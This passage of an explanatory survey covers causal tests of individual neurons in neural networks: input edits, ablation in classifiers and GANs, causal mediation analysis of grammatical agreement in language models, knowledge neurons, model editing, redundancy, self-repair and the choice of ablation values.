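effect of sky = f(other area repainted) − f(sky repainted)

DeGrave and colleagues did something similar when they swapped random patches of X-rays as well as the markers.

Synthetic inputs may also be unlike the network's training data, and a neuron's activation on them may poorly predict how it behaves on normal inputs. MAIA did best when it could use both real and generated pictures. Its scores also rose when DALL-E 3, a better image generator, replaced the original one. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that the quality of its tools limits MAIA more than its ability to use them. But DALL-E 3 also generated the pictures used for scoring, so MAIA may have gained partly from experimenting on the same kind of picture.

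The agent can also reason badly even when its pictures are good. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA is prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from small samples, and that people still need to supervise it.

Using the prompt as the label causes another problem. A picture generated from "a plane" will probably include some sky, so the original confound can return. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some of the comparison pictures also contain the concept, although researchers usually count only the pictures generated from that prompt as containing it.

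Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on every dog and 0 on everything else. We generate 100 pictures of poodles and compare them with 1,000 ordinary pictures, 100 of which show dogs, including five poodles. The average activation is 1 on the generated pictures and 0.1 on the ordinary ones, so the label "poodle" scores 0.9, the difference between the two. The label "dog", tested with 100 generated pictures of dogs, also scores 0.9. If the neuron were slightly more active on poodles than on other dogs, "poodle" would score higher than "dog".

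IoU would normally catch this, but it needs complete labels. The neuron is active on 200 pictures and the prompt accounts for only 100 of them, so "dog" and "poodle" both get an IoU of 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having a separate model check every picture for the concept, which would raise "dog" to 1 but "poodle" only to 105/200, or about 0.53. They also suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and recall on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did for language models.

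MAIA's evaluation handles part of the problem by pooling prompts. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but is labeled only "trains", a prompt about dogs may be among the seven worst fits, and the neuron's high activation would then lower the label's score. But the seven worst fits for "poodle" will tend to be things like buses and flowers, so pictures of other dogs would rarely lower its score.

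### From the neuron to the output

A well-controlled edit shows that the concept activates the neuron, at least on inputs like those tested, but not that the network uses the neuron. In the toy example of wolves and huskies, pasting snow under a husky activates neuron B, which has no effect on the score for "husky".

Measuring the output as well still doesn't show what a single neuron contributes to it. Na and colleagues masked phrases and recorded how much the error of a news classifier changed. Phrases that changed the error more when masked tended to have more neurons in the last layer labelled with them (a correlation of 0.49), although a phrase's frequency in the training data predicted the number of neurons better (0.73). The network evidently relies on some of these phrases, but masking a phrase changes every neuron that responds to it, so the change in error can't be attributed to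 any one of them.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested a more practical use on a classifier of four dog breeds. In its training data each breed usually appeared against one kind of background, and in the test data the pairings were different. They selected 50 informative neurons from the last layer and had MAIA test which ones respond to a single breed whatever the background. A new classifier trained on the 22 neurons MAIA chose was right on 83.7% of test pictures, compared with 73.1% for the original network, 77.9% for all 50 neurons and 70.5% for random sets of 22. The new classifier was trained without any data in which breed and background were unrelated.

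This is good evidence that MAIA's experiments identified what drives the neurons, because labels that confused dogs with backgrounds would not have helped. But the improvement came from a new classifier with new weights, so it doesn't show how much the original classifier relied on any one of the 22 neurons. Measuring that requires changing the neuron while keeping the picture the same.

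## What does changing a neuron show about its role?

Researchers usually change a neuron by either switching it off, which tests whether the network needs it, or giving it the activation it would have had on a different input, which tests whether it passes on a particular concept. Both methods keep the network's actual input the same.

### Switching units off in a classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) first labelled the units of VGG-16, an image classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used the version of Network Dissection that takes its outlines from a segmentation network. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. The training data had no label for airplanes, but they often appear in several of the scene classes, such as "runway" and "hangar".

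They then tried the unit as an airplane detector on ImageNet, which has two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane". They classified a picture as an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation passed a fixed threshold, which gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane pictures accepted and the share of other pictures rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

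The unit clearly responds to airplanes in new pictures too, but balanced accuracy can be high for a rare object even when most pictures above the threshold don't show it. If 85.6% of airplane pictures were above the threshold and 85.6% of other pictures were below it, a set with one picture from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have one or two airplanes and about 144 other pictures above the threshold.

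Neither figure shows whether the classifier uses its units. To find out, Bau and colleagues set the output of one unit at a time to zero, without retraining or otherwise changing the network, and measured how well the network could still tell each scene class from all the others. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

They also removed units in groups. To avoid picking units that looked important by chance, they ranked the units on training pictures and measured accuracy on new pictures.

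| Units removed (of 512) | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the top 20 units for ski resorts, the network could hardly recognise that scene, yet its overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Ski resorts are one in 365 of the test pictures, so getting every one of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Accuracy on other scenes must therefore have fallen a little too. The other classes follow the same pattern. Removing a class's own top 20 units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

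These results justify the claim that this group of 20 units is necessary for the trained network to recognise ski resorts. The last row of the table also supports a limited claim that the group is sufficient, since it preserves most of the accuracy on ski resorts when the rest of the layer is silent. Neither claim implies that every unit in the group is necessary.

The ablation also doesn't show that the snow unit helps because it detects snow. As with the hypothetical X-ray neuron, removing the unit would do the same damage if it responded to something else, such as ski lifts. The label provides the evidence that the unit detects snow, and the ablation shows that the unit matters for a scene where snow is expected. Together they are more convincing than either alone, but ruling out ski lifts would still require an input intervention.

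Bau and colleagues also counted how many classes had each unit among their four most important. Units with higher counts tended to have a higher IoU, meaning they matched their labels better, while units that were important to one class or none were harder to interpret. This makes sense if a tree detector is useful for recognising many kinds of scene. But it is a correlation across units, and common objects might simply be both easier to match and more widely useful.

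Adversarial attacks gave some independent support for the rankings. These attacks alter a picture too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change the classifier's answer. When Bau and colleagues made the classifier label a ski resort as a bedroom, activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units whose activations changed most were those the ablations had identified as important to the original class or the false one.

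### Adding and removing objects in generated pictures

A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and a second network, which learns to tell these pictures from real photographs. The generator learns to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) labelled a generator's units much as they would a classifier's, by comparing where each unit is active with where objects appear in the picture, which here is the network's output rather than its input.

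In a classifier, the picture causes the unit's activity, but in a generator the unit is active before the picture exists, so a unit that matches trees cannot be detecting them. It may help to draw the trees, or it may have no effect and match them only because earlier layers drive both this unit and the ones that draw them. IoU alone is not enough to distinguish these two possibilities.

*GAN Dissection* therefore forces a set of units to zero (ablation) or to a high constant value (insertion), and has a segmentation network measure how much of the picture shows the object. The average causal effect of the units is

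effect = (object's area with units inserted − object's area with units ablated) / object's usual area

Dividing the difference in an object's area by its usual area makes the effects on rare and common objects comparable. If trees normally cover 10% of the picture, but cover 30% with the units on and 4% with them off, the effect is (30 − 4)/10 = 2.6.

In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in one layer of a church-scene generator by how well they matched "tree". Removing the top 20 erased 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures and left the buildings unchanged. Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues think the generator had already computed what was behind the trees, but later layers may fill the gap only after the tree units are removed.

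The units that best match a concept are not always the ones with the largest effect on it. Testing every set of 20 units out of 512 is impossible because there are more than 10³⁵ such sets. *GAN Dissection* instead assigns each unit a number from 0 (no change) to 1 (full ablation or insertion), and adjusts all the numbers together to increase the causal effect while keeping them as low as possible. Removing the units with the highest numbers erased more trees than removing the same number of units with the highest IoU.

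Some objects were harder to remove than others. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. *GAN Dissection* suggests that the generator has learned to treat some objects as optional and others as part of what defines the room.

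The effect of changing a group of units can depend on where in the image they are changed. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units to a high value at one spot on a building, and a door appeared there in a size and style that suited the building. Adding a door was easiest where there was already a window. The same change in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door. They traced such changes through the later layers and found a much larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky, so later layers suppress a door that doesn't fit.

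The door units are therefore sufficient to produce a door in some places but not in others. Whether units are sufficient always depends on what the rest of the network is doing, and insertion tests this only in the settings the researchers try.

A single unit can also predict a feature without being necessary for it. In a model that generates pictures of kitchens, a threshold on unit 314 predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But many pictures had large windows when the unit was inactive, so the model can produce them without it.

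The most practical result in *GAN Dissection* was that switching off certain units improved the generated pictures. People looked through the pictures that most activated each unit and, in about 10 minutes, found 20 units that went with visible flaws. Switching these off reduced the distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14. As a control, switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for pictures made with the random units off. The improvement must therefore depend on which units were switched off.

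### Borrowing an activation from another sentence

Ablation shows that a neuron matters, but not what information it passes on. Causal mediation analysis addresses this by changing one concept in the input and measuring how much of the effect on the output goes through the neuron. In the standard example, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug for a disease gives patients a headache. Some take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug affects the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, the mediator.

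In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons in language models as mediators. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They then asked how much of this change passes through each neuron. Unlike a doctor, who cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it, researchers can run a network on the same sentence as often as they like, with any neuron set to any value.

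Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, used the method to study subject-verb agreement. Take the opening "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is". The outcome is the ratio

y = p(are) / p(is)

A model that gets agreement right has a y below 1. Now change the subject to "keys" and keep the two verbs where they are in the ratio. The correct verb is on top, so y should rise above 1. The total effect is

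total effect = y for "keys" / y for "key" − 1

To measure what one neuron carries, run the model on "keys" and record the neuron's activation. Then run it on "key" with that neuron set to the recorded value and everything before it unchanged. The natural indirect effect is

indirect effect = y for "key" with the neuron's "keys" value / y for "key" − 1

Suppose that after "key", the wrong verb "are" is 0.02 times as likely as "is", so y = p(are)/p(is) = 0.02. After "keys", the wrong verb is "is". If it is 0.05 times as likely as "are", then p(are)/p(is) is 1/0.05 = 20. The total effect of changing "key" to "keys" is 20/0.02 − 1 = 999. If giving one neuron its "keys" value, with "key" as the input, raises y from 0.02 to 0.03, that neuron's indirect effect is 0.03/0.02 − 1 = 0.5.

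The direct effect is the change in the output when we change the sentence but hold the neuron at its old value. It measures the sentence's influence through every route except that neuron.

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, explain that "natural" refers to the borrowed value, which is an activation that a real sentence produces. The neuron may never have an activation of zero. Using a borrowed value also makes the result specific to a concept, such as grammatical number. A neuron that is equally active on "key" and "keys" has an indirect effect of 0, even if switching it off would ruin every prediction.

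In the toy example of wolves and huskies, none of the three neurons mediates the effect of pasting snow under the husky, because none of them both responds to the snow and affects the score.

A positive indirect effect therefore shows that some of the effect of changing grammatical number passes through the neuron. It doesn't show that the neuron is necessary, because other neurons may carry the same information (see the next section). The minimal pair also limits how precisely we can name the concept. "Keys" differs from "key" in its final "s" as well as in number, so the neuron may be carrying information about the spelling, which is as much a problem here as it is for input interventions.

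### Why the effects of single neurons look so small

Because the formula uses ratios, the indirect effect of 0.5 in the worked example is less negligible than it looks next to the total effect of 999. If 17 neurons each multiplied y by 1.5, together they would multiply it by about 985, almost the whole effect, even though their separate indirect effects would add up to only 8.5.

Vig and colleagues reported that in the smallest standard version of GPT-2, the indirect effects of individual neurons on gendered pronouns added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons amplify one another. Some of the gap could come from adding effects that multiply, but this may not explain all of it, since they report that their results held under other measures.

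Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. On a log scale, the example neuron accounts for log 1.5 / log 1,000, or about 6% of the total effect. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines the total effect as the logarithm of a ratio of odds, partly to make positive and negative effects symmetric.

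Ban and colleagues also applied the method to distributivity. Linguists call a verb phrase like "laughed" distributive because if Mia and Lin laughed, then Mia laughed. If Mia and Lin pushed a rock, it is less certain that Mia pushed one by herself, because they may have pushed it together. Ban and colleagues found that information about this difference was concentrated in the middle layers of the models they tested. However, their intervention is much less precise than adding an "s". It replaces the whole verb phrase with a random one of the other type, so the two sentences differ in far more than distributivity.

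### Two patterns for one rule of grammar

Finlayson and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2 and two other language models on six sentence structures. When the verb came right after the subject, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model's size. With random weights, the effects were near zero, so the preference for the correct verb came from training. Putting an adverb before the verb increased the total effect, and putting another noun there reduced it.

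Finlayson and colleagues then calculated the indirect effect of every neuron and averaged the top 5% in each layer. In sentences like "The athlete confuses", the average rose from layer to layer. When anything came between the subject and verb, even a single adverb, the average peaked at the word embeddings (the numbers that first represent each word) and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They conclude that GPT-2 uses two mechanisms for agreement, one of which it uses only when the subject and verb are adjacent. Transformer-XL, another language model, showed the same two patterns. XLNet, which sees words in many different orders during training, showed only one pattern.

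Some of this difference may follow from how the network is built. Vig and colleagues changed neurons only at the position of the profession word, such as "nurse". Suppose we do the same at the subject. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the last layer's activations at the final word of the prompt. If the subject is that final word, changing the last layer there affects the prediction directly. If other words follow the subject, the same change has no effect, because no later layer can carry it to the final word. The network must have copied the subject's number there in an earlier layer.

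This can't explain everything, because Mueller and colleagues also found two patterns in BERT and similar models, which predict a missing word at a separate blank position even when the subject is right beside it. The patterns appeared in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. These patterns don't show whether the network has two mechanisms or one whose result it uses differently in different sentences.

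### Are these neurons specific to agreement?

Finlayson and colleagues found that sentence structures with similar grammar tended to share more of their top neurons. In the medium-sized GPT-2, this overlap matched grammatical similarity best at layer 21 of 24. They picked that layer because it matched best, so some of the agreement may be luck.

Mueller and colleagues tested more directly whether the neurons only track which words often occur together. If so, they should also mediate the effect of swapping "police" for "coaxial" before "officer". The researchers ranked neurons by their indirect effect on such word pairs, and on matches of meaning such as "red apple". In a multilingual BERT and in XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word, the top 30 neurons for these tests barely overlapped with the top 30 for agreement. Different agreement structures, by contrast, shared many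 of their top neurons. Two random sets of 30 from BERT's 9,984 neurons would share even one neuron less than 9% of the time.

This control makes it much more plausible that the neurons handle agreement specifically. The neurons were less general across languages. English and French shared some of them in XGLM, but very few in the multilingual BERT.

More recent work supports a broader category that covers several kinds of agreement. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified the units most responsive to each of 67 kinds of English grammar in seven open models and confirmed that the models' performance depended on them. Subject-verb agreement shared many of these units with other kinds of agreement, such as that between "these" and "books".

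In Vig and colleagues' gender test, changing 4% of the neurons in the small GPT-2 had as large an effect as changing all of them. For agreement between adjacent words, Mueller and colleagues matched the effect of changing every neuron by changing about 1% in BERT and 17.5% in the medium-sized GPT-2. Changing only the most influential neurons could exceed the total effect. In the multilingual BERT, the total effect was close to zero, while the most influential group of neurons had an effect of about 340. Many other neurons had weak effects in the opposite direction, so a test of the whole model's output would not have shown how strongly some neurons respond to grammatical number.

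### Down to a few neurons

In the mediation studies above, the "neurons" are the numbers that carry information from one layer to the next. Neurons inside a layer are more promising to study because, as Elhage and colleagues explained, the activation function acts on each one separately.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared different kinds of units in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of units such that the model keeps subject-verb agreement when all other units are fixed at their average values, and loses it when the units in the set are fixed instead. This set was about 100 times smaller when the units were neurons inside the layers than when they were the layers' outputs. With a better way of ranking neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect results, as few as with sparse autoencoder features.

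They also found one neuron with a strong effect by itself. They gave an instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2. For most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital ("Austin") to the state ("Texas"). The neuron's automatic label describes the word "is" in statements about state capitals, but doesn't mention that the neuron helps determine whether the model names a capital.

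Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, got agreement down to 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They measure necessity and sufficiency separately. Both start from the agreement gap G, the average logarithm of how many times likelier one verb form is than the other:

necessity = (G − G with the components at their averages) / G

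sufficiency = (G − G with the components' swapped values) / (G − G for the swapped sentence)

The swapped values come from the sentence with the other subject, as in mediation analysis. A necessity of 100% means ablation removes the preference for the correct verb. A sufficiency of 100% means changing these components alone has the same effect as changing the subject.

The gap was 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on the swapped ones. Setting the 18 neurons and the head to their average values lowered it to 0.76, so their necessity is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Giving them their values from the swapped sentences lowered it to −2.29, so their sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29)/6.96, or 83%. Using all the neurons in the layers studied, about 6,000 times as many, with the same head gave a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%.

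The head alone accounts for much of the effect, scoring 67% for necessity and 68% for sufficiency. The ten neurons before it are highly active at plural subjects, and the head carries their signal to the end of the prompt, where eight more neurons raise or lower the probability of the matching verb. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) describes a similar arrangement in Gemma 2B, where one head writes a signal for whether the subject is singular or plural and a small set of neurons in the last layers reads it. Changing that signal along the direction found in English also switched Spanish verbs between singular and plural.

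Yao and colleagues chose some of the 18 neurons by hand and don't present the set as the complete mechanism. The set also worked on new sentence structures and on sentences from Wikipedia, with 73% necessity and 82% sufficiency, but it failed on sentences with an added adverb.

A component's role can also change during training. Pythia-1B had learned subject-verb agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when two other heads carried the subject's grammatical number. By step 18,000 the final head had become the most important, although the model's accuracy had hardly changed. Anyone who retrains a model would therefore have to test its neurons again, even if it behaves the same.

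### The cost of testing each neuron

Similarity-based methods need only one run of the network per input, because a single run yields every neuron's activation. Neuron interventions need a new run for each neuron and each input. The table gives estimates of the computation required, based on the sizes of the networks and datasets in these studies.

| Test | Runs for one neuron | Runs for all neurons |
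| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation, last convolutional layer of VGG-16, 36,500 pictures | 36,500 | 18.7 million |
| Mediation, medium-sized GPT-2, 300 prompts | 300 | 7.7 million |

The first row takes less computation than it appears to, because the layers before the ablated unit don't change and only the last few need to run again. One set of runs gives the unit's importance for all 365 scene classes. In the second row, each sentence structure needs its own 300 prompts. Testing combinations of neurons takes even more computation, so Mueller and colleagues added neurons to their groups about 100 at a time.

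Gradients give a first estimate of neurons' effects with less computation. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust the weights, can produce the gradients for all the neurons. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which multiplies each neuron's activation, or the difference in its activation between the two sentences, by a gradient computed on a simplified version of the network. With 300 pairs of sentences, RelP can rank every neuron in about 300 backward passes.

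The ranking is only an estimate, because it assumes that a large change has the same effect as many small ones. Yao and colleagues use it to choose candidate neurons, then intervene on them in the real network. Intervening is feasible for a few dozen neurons.

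## What can make a causal test misleading?

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) also ranked neurons with gradients and then intervened on the highest-ranked few. Based on the results, they proposed that a handful of neurons express each fact a language model has learned. Other researchers have since challenged most steps of the argument, and their objections apply to many other causal tests.

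### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues gave BERT sentences with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". BERT has 12 layers, with 3,072 neurons inside each. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the neuron's effect on the output as its activation rises from zero to its normal value:

score = a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here a is the neuron's normal activation at the blank, P(v) is the probability of the right answer when researchers set the activation to v, and P′ is the slope of P. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

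"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" scored neurons on several wordings of each fact. It kept the neurons that reached at least 20% of the top score for a wording, then dropped those that did so for too few wordings. The second filter should remove neurons that respond to a particular word or sentence structure. About four neurons per fact remained. Two facts of the same kind, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none.

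Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for their high activation had little effect. Dai and colleagues also rewrote the weights through which the knowledge neurons affect the output, aiming to replace one answer with another. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons. They hypothesised that BERT stores facts in these parts of its layers and that the knowledge neurons express them.

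The zeroing result is less impressive than it looks. By basic calculus, the score equals P(a) − P(0), which is how far the probability falls when that neuron alone is set to zero. Dai and colleagues therefore tested the effect of zeroing on neurons they had already selected for that effect. The doubling and editing tests depend less on how the neurons were selected. The 29% fall is also relative, so a probability of 0.60 would drop to about 0.43, and the right answer could easily still rank first.

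"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" tested its neurons on sentences from the web. Their average activation was 0.485 when the sentence mentioned both parts of the fact and the answer was hidden, and 0.019 when it mentioned only the first part and a random word was hidden. But for a fact whose answer is "Dublin", BERT was about to predict "Dublin" in the first kind of sentence and some other word in the second. A neuron that merely helps produce the word "Dublin" would show the same difference.

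### Facts or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. It identified the same neuron in BERT for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and a second neuron for most pairings with "this" or "that". Setting the "these"/"those" neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, although the search had used neither of them.

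It also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" usually comes before a plural but doesn't require one ("scattered rioting" is fine). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and that such neurons hold "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

They add that the interventions rarely change the model's output. Zeroing the grammar neurons reversed BERT's choice between the correct and incorrect word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons in two other models produced the new answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time.

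The evidence from "scattered" is good, but the low success rates are harder to interpret. If BERT strongly prefers the correct word, a neuron can contribute a lot to that preference without being able to reverse it. The same method also finds grammar neurons, which shows that it finds neurons that influence the next word for any reason. This doesn't refute the claim about facts either, but it means the search alone can't establish that a neuron stores a fact.

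Balogh (2026, *Darkness Visible*) takes the criticism further for the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Across 20 prompts about different facts, the highest-scoring neurons were largely the same, and eight of them ranked among the highest for at least 16 prompts. If these neurons stored separate facts, different ones should have scored highest for "Paris" and "Jupiter". Balogh argues that they strengthen or weaken an answer that earlier parts of the network have already supplied.

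Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. This is odd, because zeroing a single neuron with a positive score must lower that probability. Either the 20 neurons interact strongly, or some had large negative scores. Balogh leaves open whether BERT works the same way. Dai and colleagues found that unrelated facts shared almost no neurons, which suggests that BERT may not.

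The older view that language models store facts in their MLP layers still has support. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the earlier studies strong evidence for it, though this doesn't establish much about single neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, called "entity cells", that are each tied to one person or thing, including under other names and misspellings. Activating such a neuron on a placeholder word could give the model access to facts about that entity, more so than activating the wrong neuron or using an average over entities. These comparisons are better controls than highly active neurons because they test whether the effect is specific to the entity.

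### The place to edit

A successful edit seems to confirm that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They worked with whole layers, not single neurons.

They used causal tracing to locate a fact. They added random noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the normal activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. They edited the fact with ROME, which rewrites weights in one layer.

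Facts were no easier to edit in the layers where tracing had located them. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across the layers tested, the choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME worked almost perfectly in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in its success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and the tracing result never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in how well edits worked. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. The edits by Dai and colleagues therefore show that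 their neurons can change BERT's answer, but they are weaker evidence that those neurons originally stored it.

Hase and colleagues also conclude that understanding a model's mechanism may not always help in changing its behaviour. Niu and colleagues disagree, and think existing editing methods work badly because they use too little of the mechanism and ignore the attention heads. After they used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This shows that the edit was narrow, but it doesn't prove that the edit was in the wrong place, because a model could store the two directions of a fact separately.

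### Redundancy

Testing one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that matter. Suppose two neurons both detect snow, and the next layer recognises snow if either is active. Switching off both stops the next layer from recognising snow, but switching off only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters.

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports a similar arrangement for facts, in which separate sets of neurons hold the same fact and at least one set must be active for the model to get it right. Each set may also serve other facts, so it isn't simply a spare copy.

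Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed neurons one at a time and in pairs from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its first layer has only 20 neurons, so they could test pairs directly. Removing certain pairs did more damage than the two single removals added together. For one pair, over half of the 6s were misread only when both neurons were gone.

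Meyes and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, but their measure of damage, the number of correct answers, could produce the same result. Suppose the score for "6" leads the next digit by 10 points, and each of two neurons adds 6 points to that lead. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 4, so the answer is still right. Removing both puts "6" behind by 2, so the answer is wrong, even though the two neurons may detect different parts of the digit. Measuring the scores instead would help distinguish the two explanations.

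### Self-repair

Removing a component sometimes changes how the rest of the network behaves. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured each layer's importance both by how much its output directly adds to the score of the predicted word and by how far that score falls when they ablate the layer.

The second number was smaller than the first for most prompts and layers, although it should be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information. Ablating the attention heads of layer 18, for example, made those of layer 20 contribute more, which partly made up for the loss. Later layers that normally lower the score of the predicted word also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and might have explained this resilience.

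In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads and found self-repair on text like the models' training data. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from case to case.

When a neuron is removed, later neurons can appear to repair part of the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation than the network detecting damage and responding to it, which is that the later neurons follow the same rule as before but receive different input. Suppose one neuron adds 5 points to the score for "true", and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. Together they add 3 points. Removing the first neuron also removes the later neuron's 2-point subtraction, so the score falls by 3 points instead of 5.

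Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged pairs of statements, one true and one false. In each model, giving one or two neurons the activations they have on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then weakened the signal from these neurons step by step and measured 81 later units (single neurons or other directions). The influence of 68 units changed roughly in a straight line with the signal, and 52 of these worked against the signal. If a unit switched on only after damage, its influence would have stayed flat and then jumped.

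This is good evidence that much of the compensation is present before the ablation, at least for true-or-false verdicts. The high share of opposing units may not be typical, because the researchers picked units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

In the example with the two neurons, the tested neuron contributes 5 points directly, but the network would lose only 3 points without it. Both numbers are correct, but a researcher who wants to know what the neuron does needs the 5, while an engineer deciding whether to delete it needs the 3.

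### The value that replaces the activation

An ablation has to put some number in place of the neuron's activation. Researchers usually choose zero, the neuron's average or its activation on another input, and treat all of these as removing its signal. Ahmad and colleagues show how different they can be by placing each value on one scale:

dose = (value put in − midpoint) / half the difference

The midpoint and the difference come from the neuron's activations on the two statements of a pair. When the model is reading the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the information about which statement is true, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its activation for the false statement.

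Take a neuron with activations of 3 on one true statement and 1 on its false partner, and 2.1 and 1.9 on another pair. Suppose its average over the whole dataset is 2.5. The same three replacement values then give these doses:

| Value put in | Dose for the pair 3 and 1 | Dose for the pair 2.1 and 1.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | −2 | −20 |
| Dataset average (2.5) | +0.5 | +5 |
| Activation on another input (1.5) | −0.5 | −5 |

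None of the six interventions removes the signal. Setting the neuron to its average leaves half of the signal in the first pair of statements and multiplies it by five in the second. Setting the neuron to zero reverses the signal and makes it larger in both pairs, especially in the second, where the neuron barely distinguished the statements to begin with.

If this neuron's activation always stays between 1 and 3, setting it to zero also gives it a value it never normally has. Training adjusted the later layers only for activations that occurred, so their response to other values may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, the relation between dose and effect was linear only for doses between −1 and +1, and the effect levelled off at more extreme values. Doubling an activation, as Dai and colleagues did, or steering strongly can also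 take a neuron outside its usual range.

Replacing a neuron's activation with one from another real input uses a value the neuron can produce, though it may be very unusual for the sentence in question. The result also depends on which input supplies the replacement. When McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts, the effect varied a lot from one prompt to the next, although the average was reasonable. It seems best to try several values, report how they compare with the neuron's normal range, and be suspicious of an effect that appears only when the activation is set to zero.

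### Controls for a drop in performance

As with the snow unit in the scene classifier, a drop in performance doesn't show which concept was involved. Removing one neuron from the digit network of Meyes and colleagues cut overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and the network then misread most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Someone who had tested only 4s might have called the neuron a "4" neuron.

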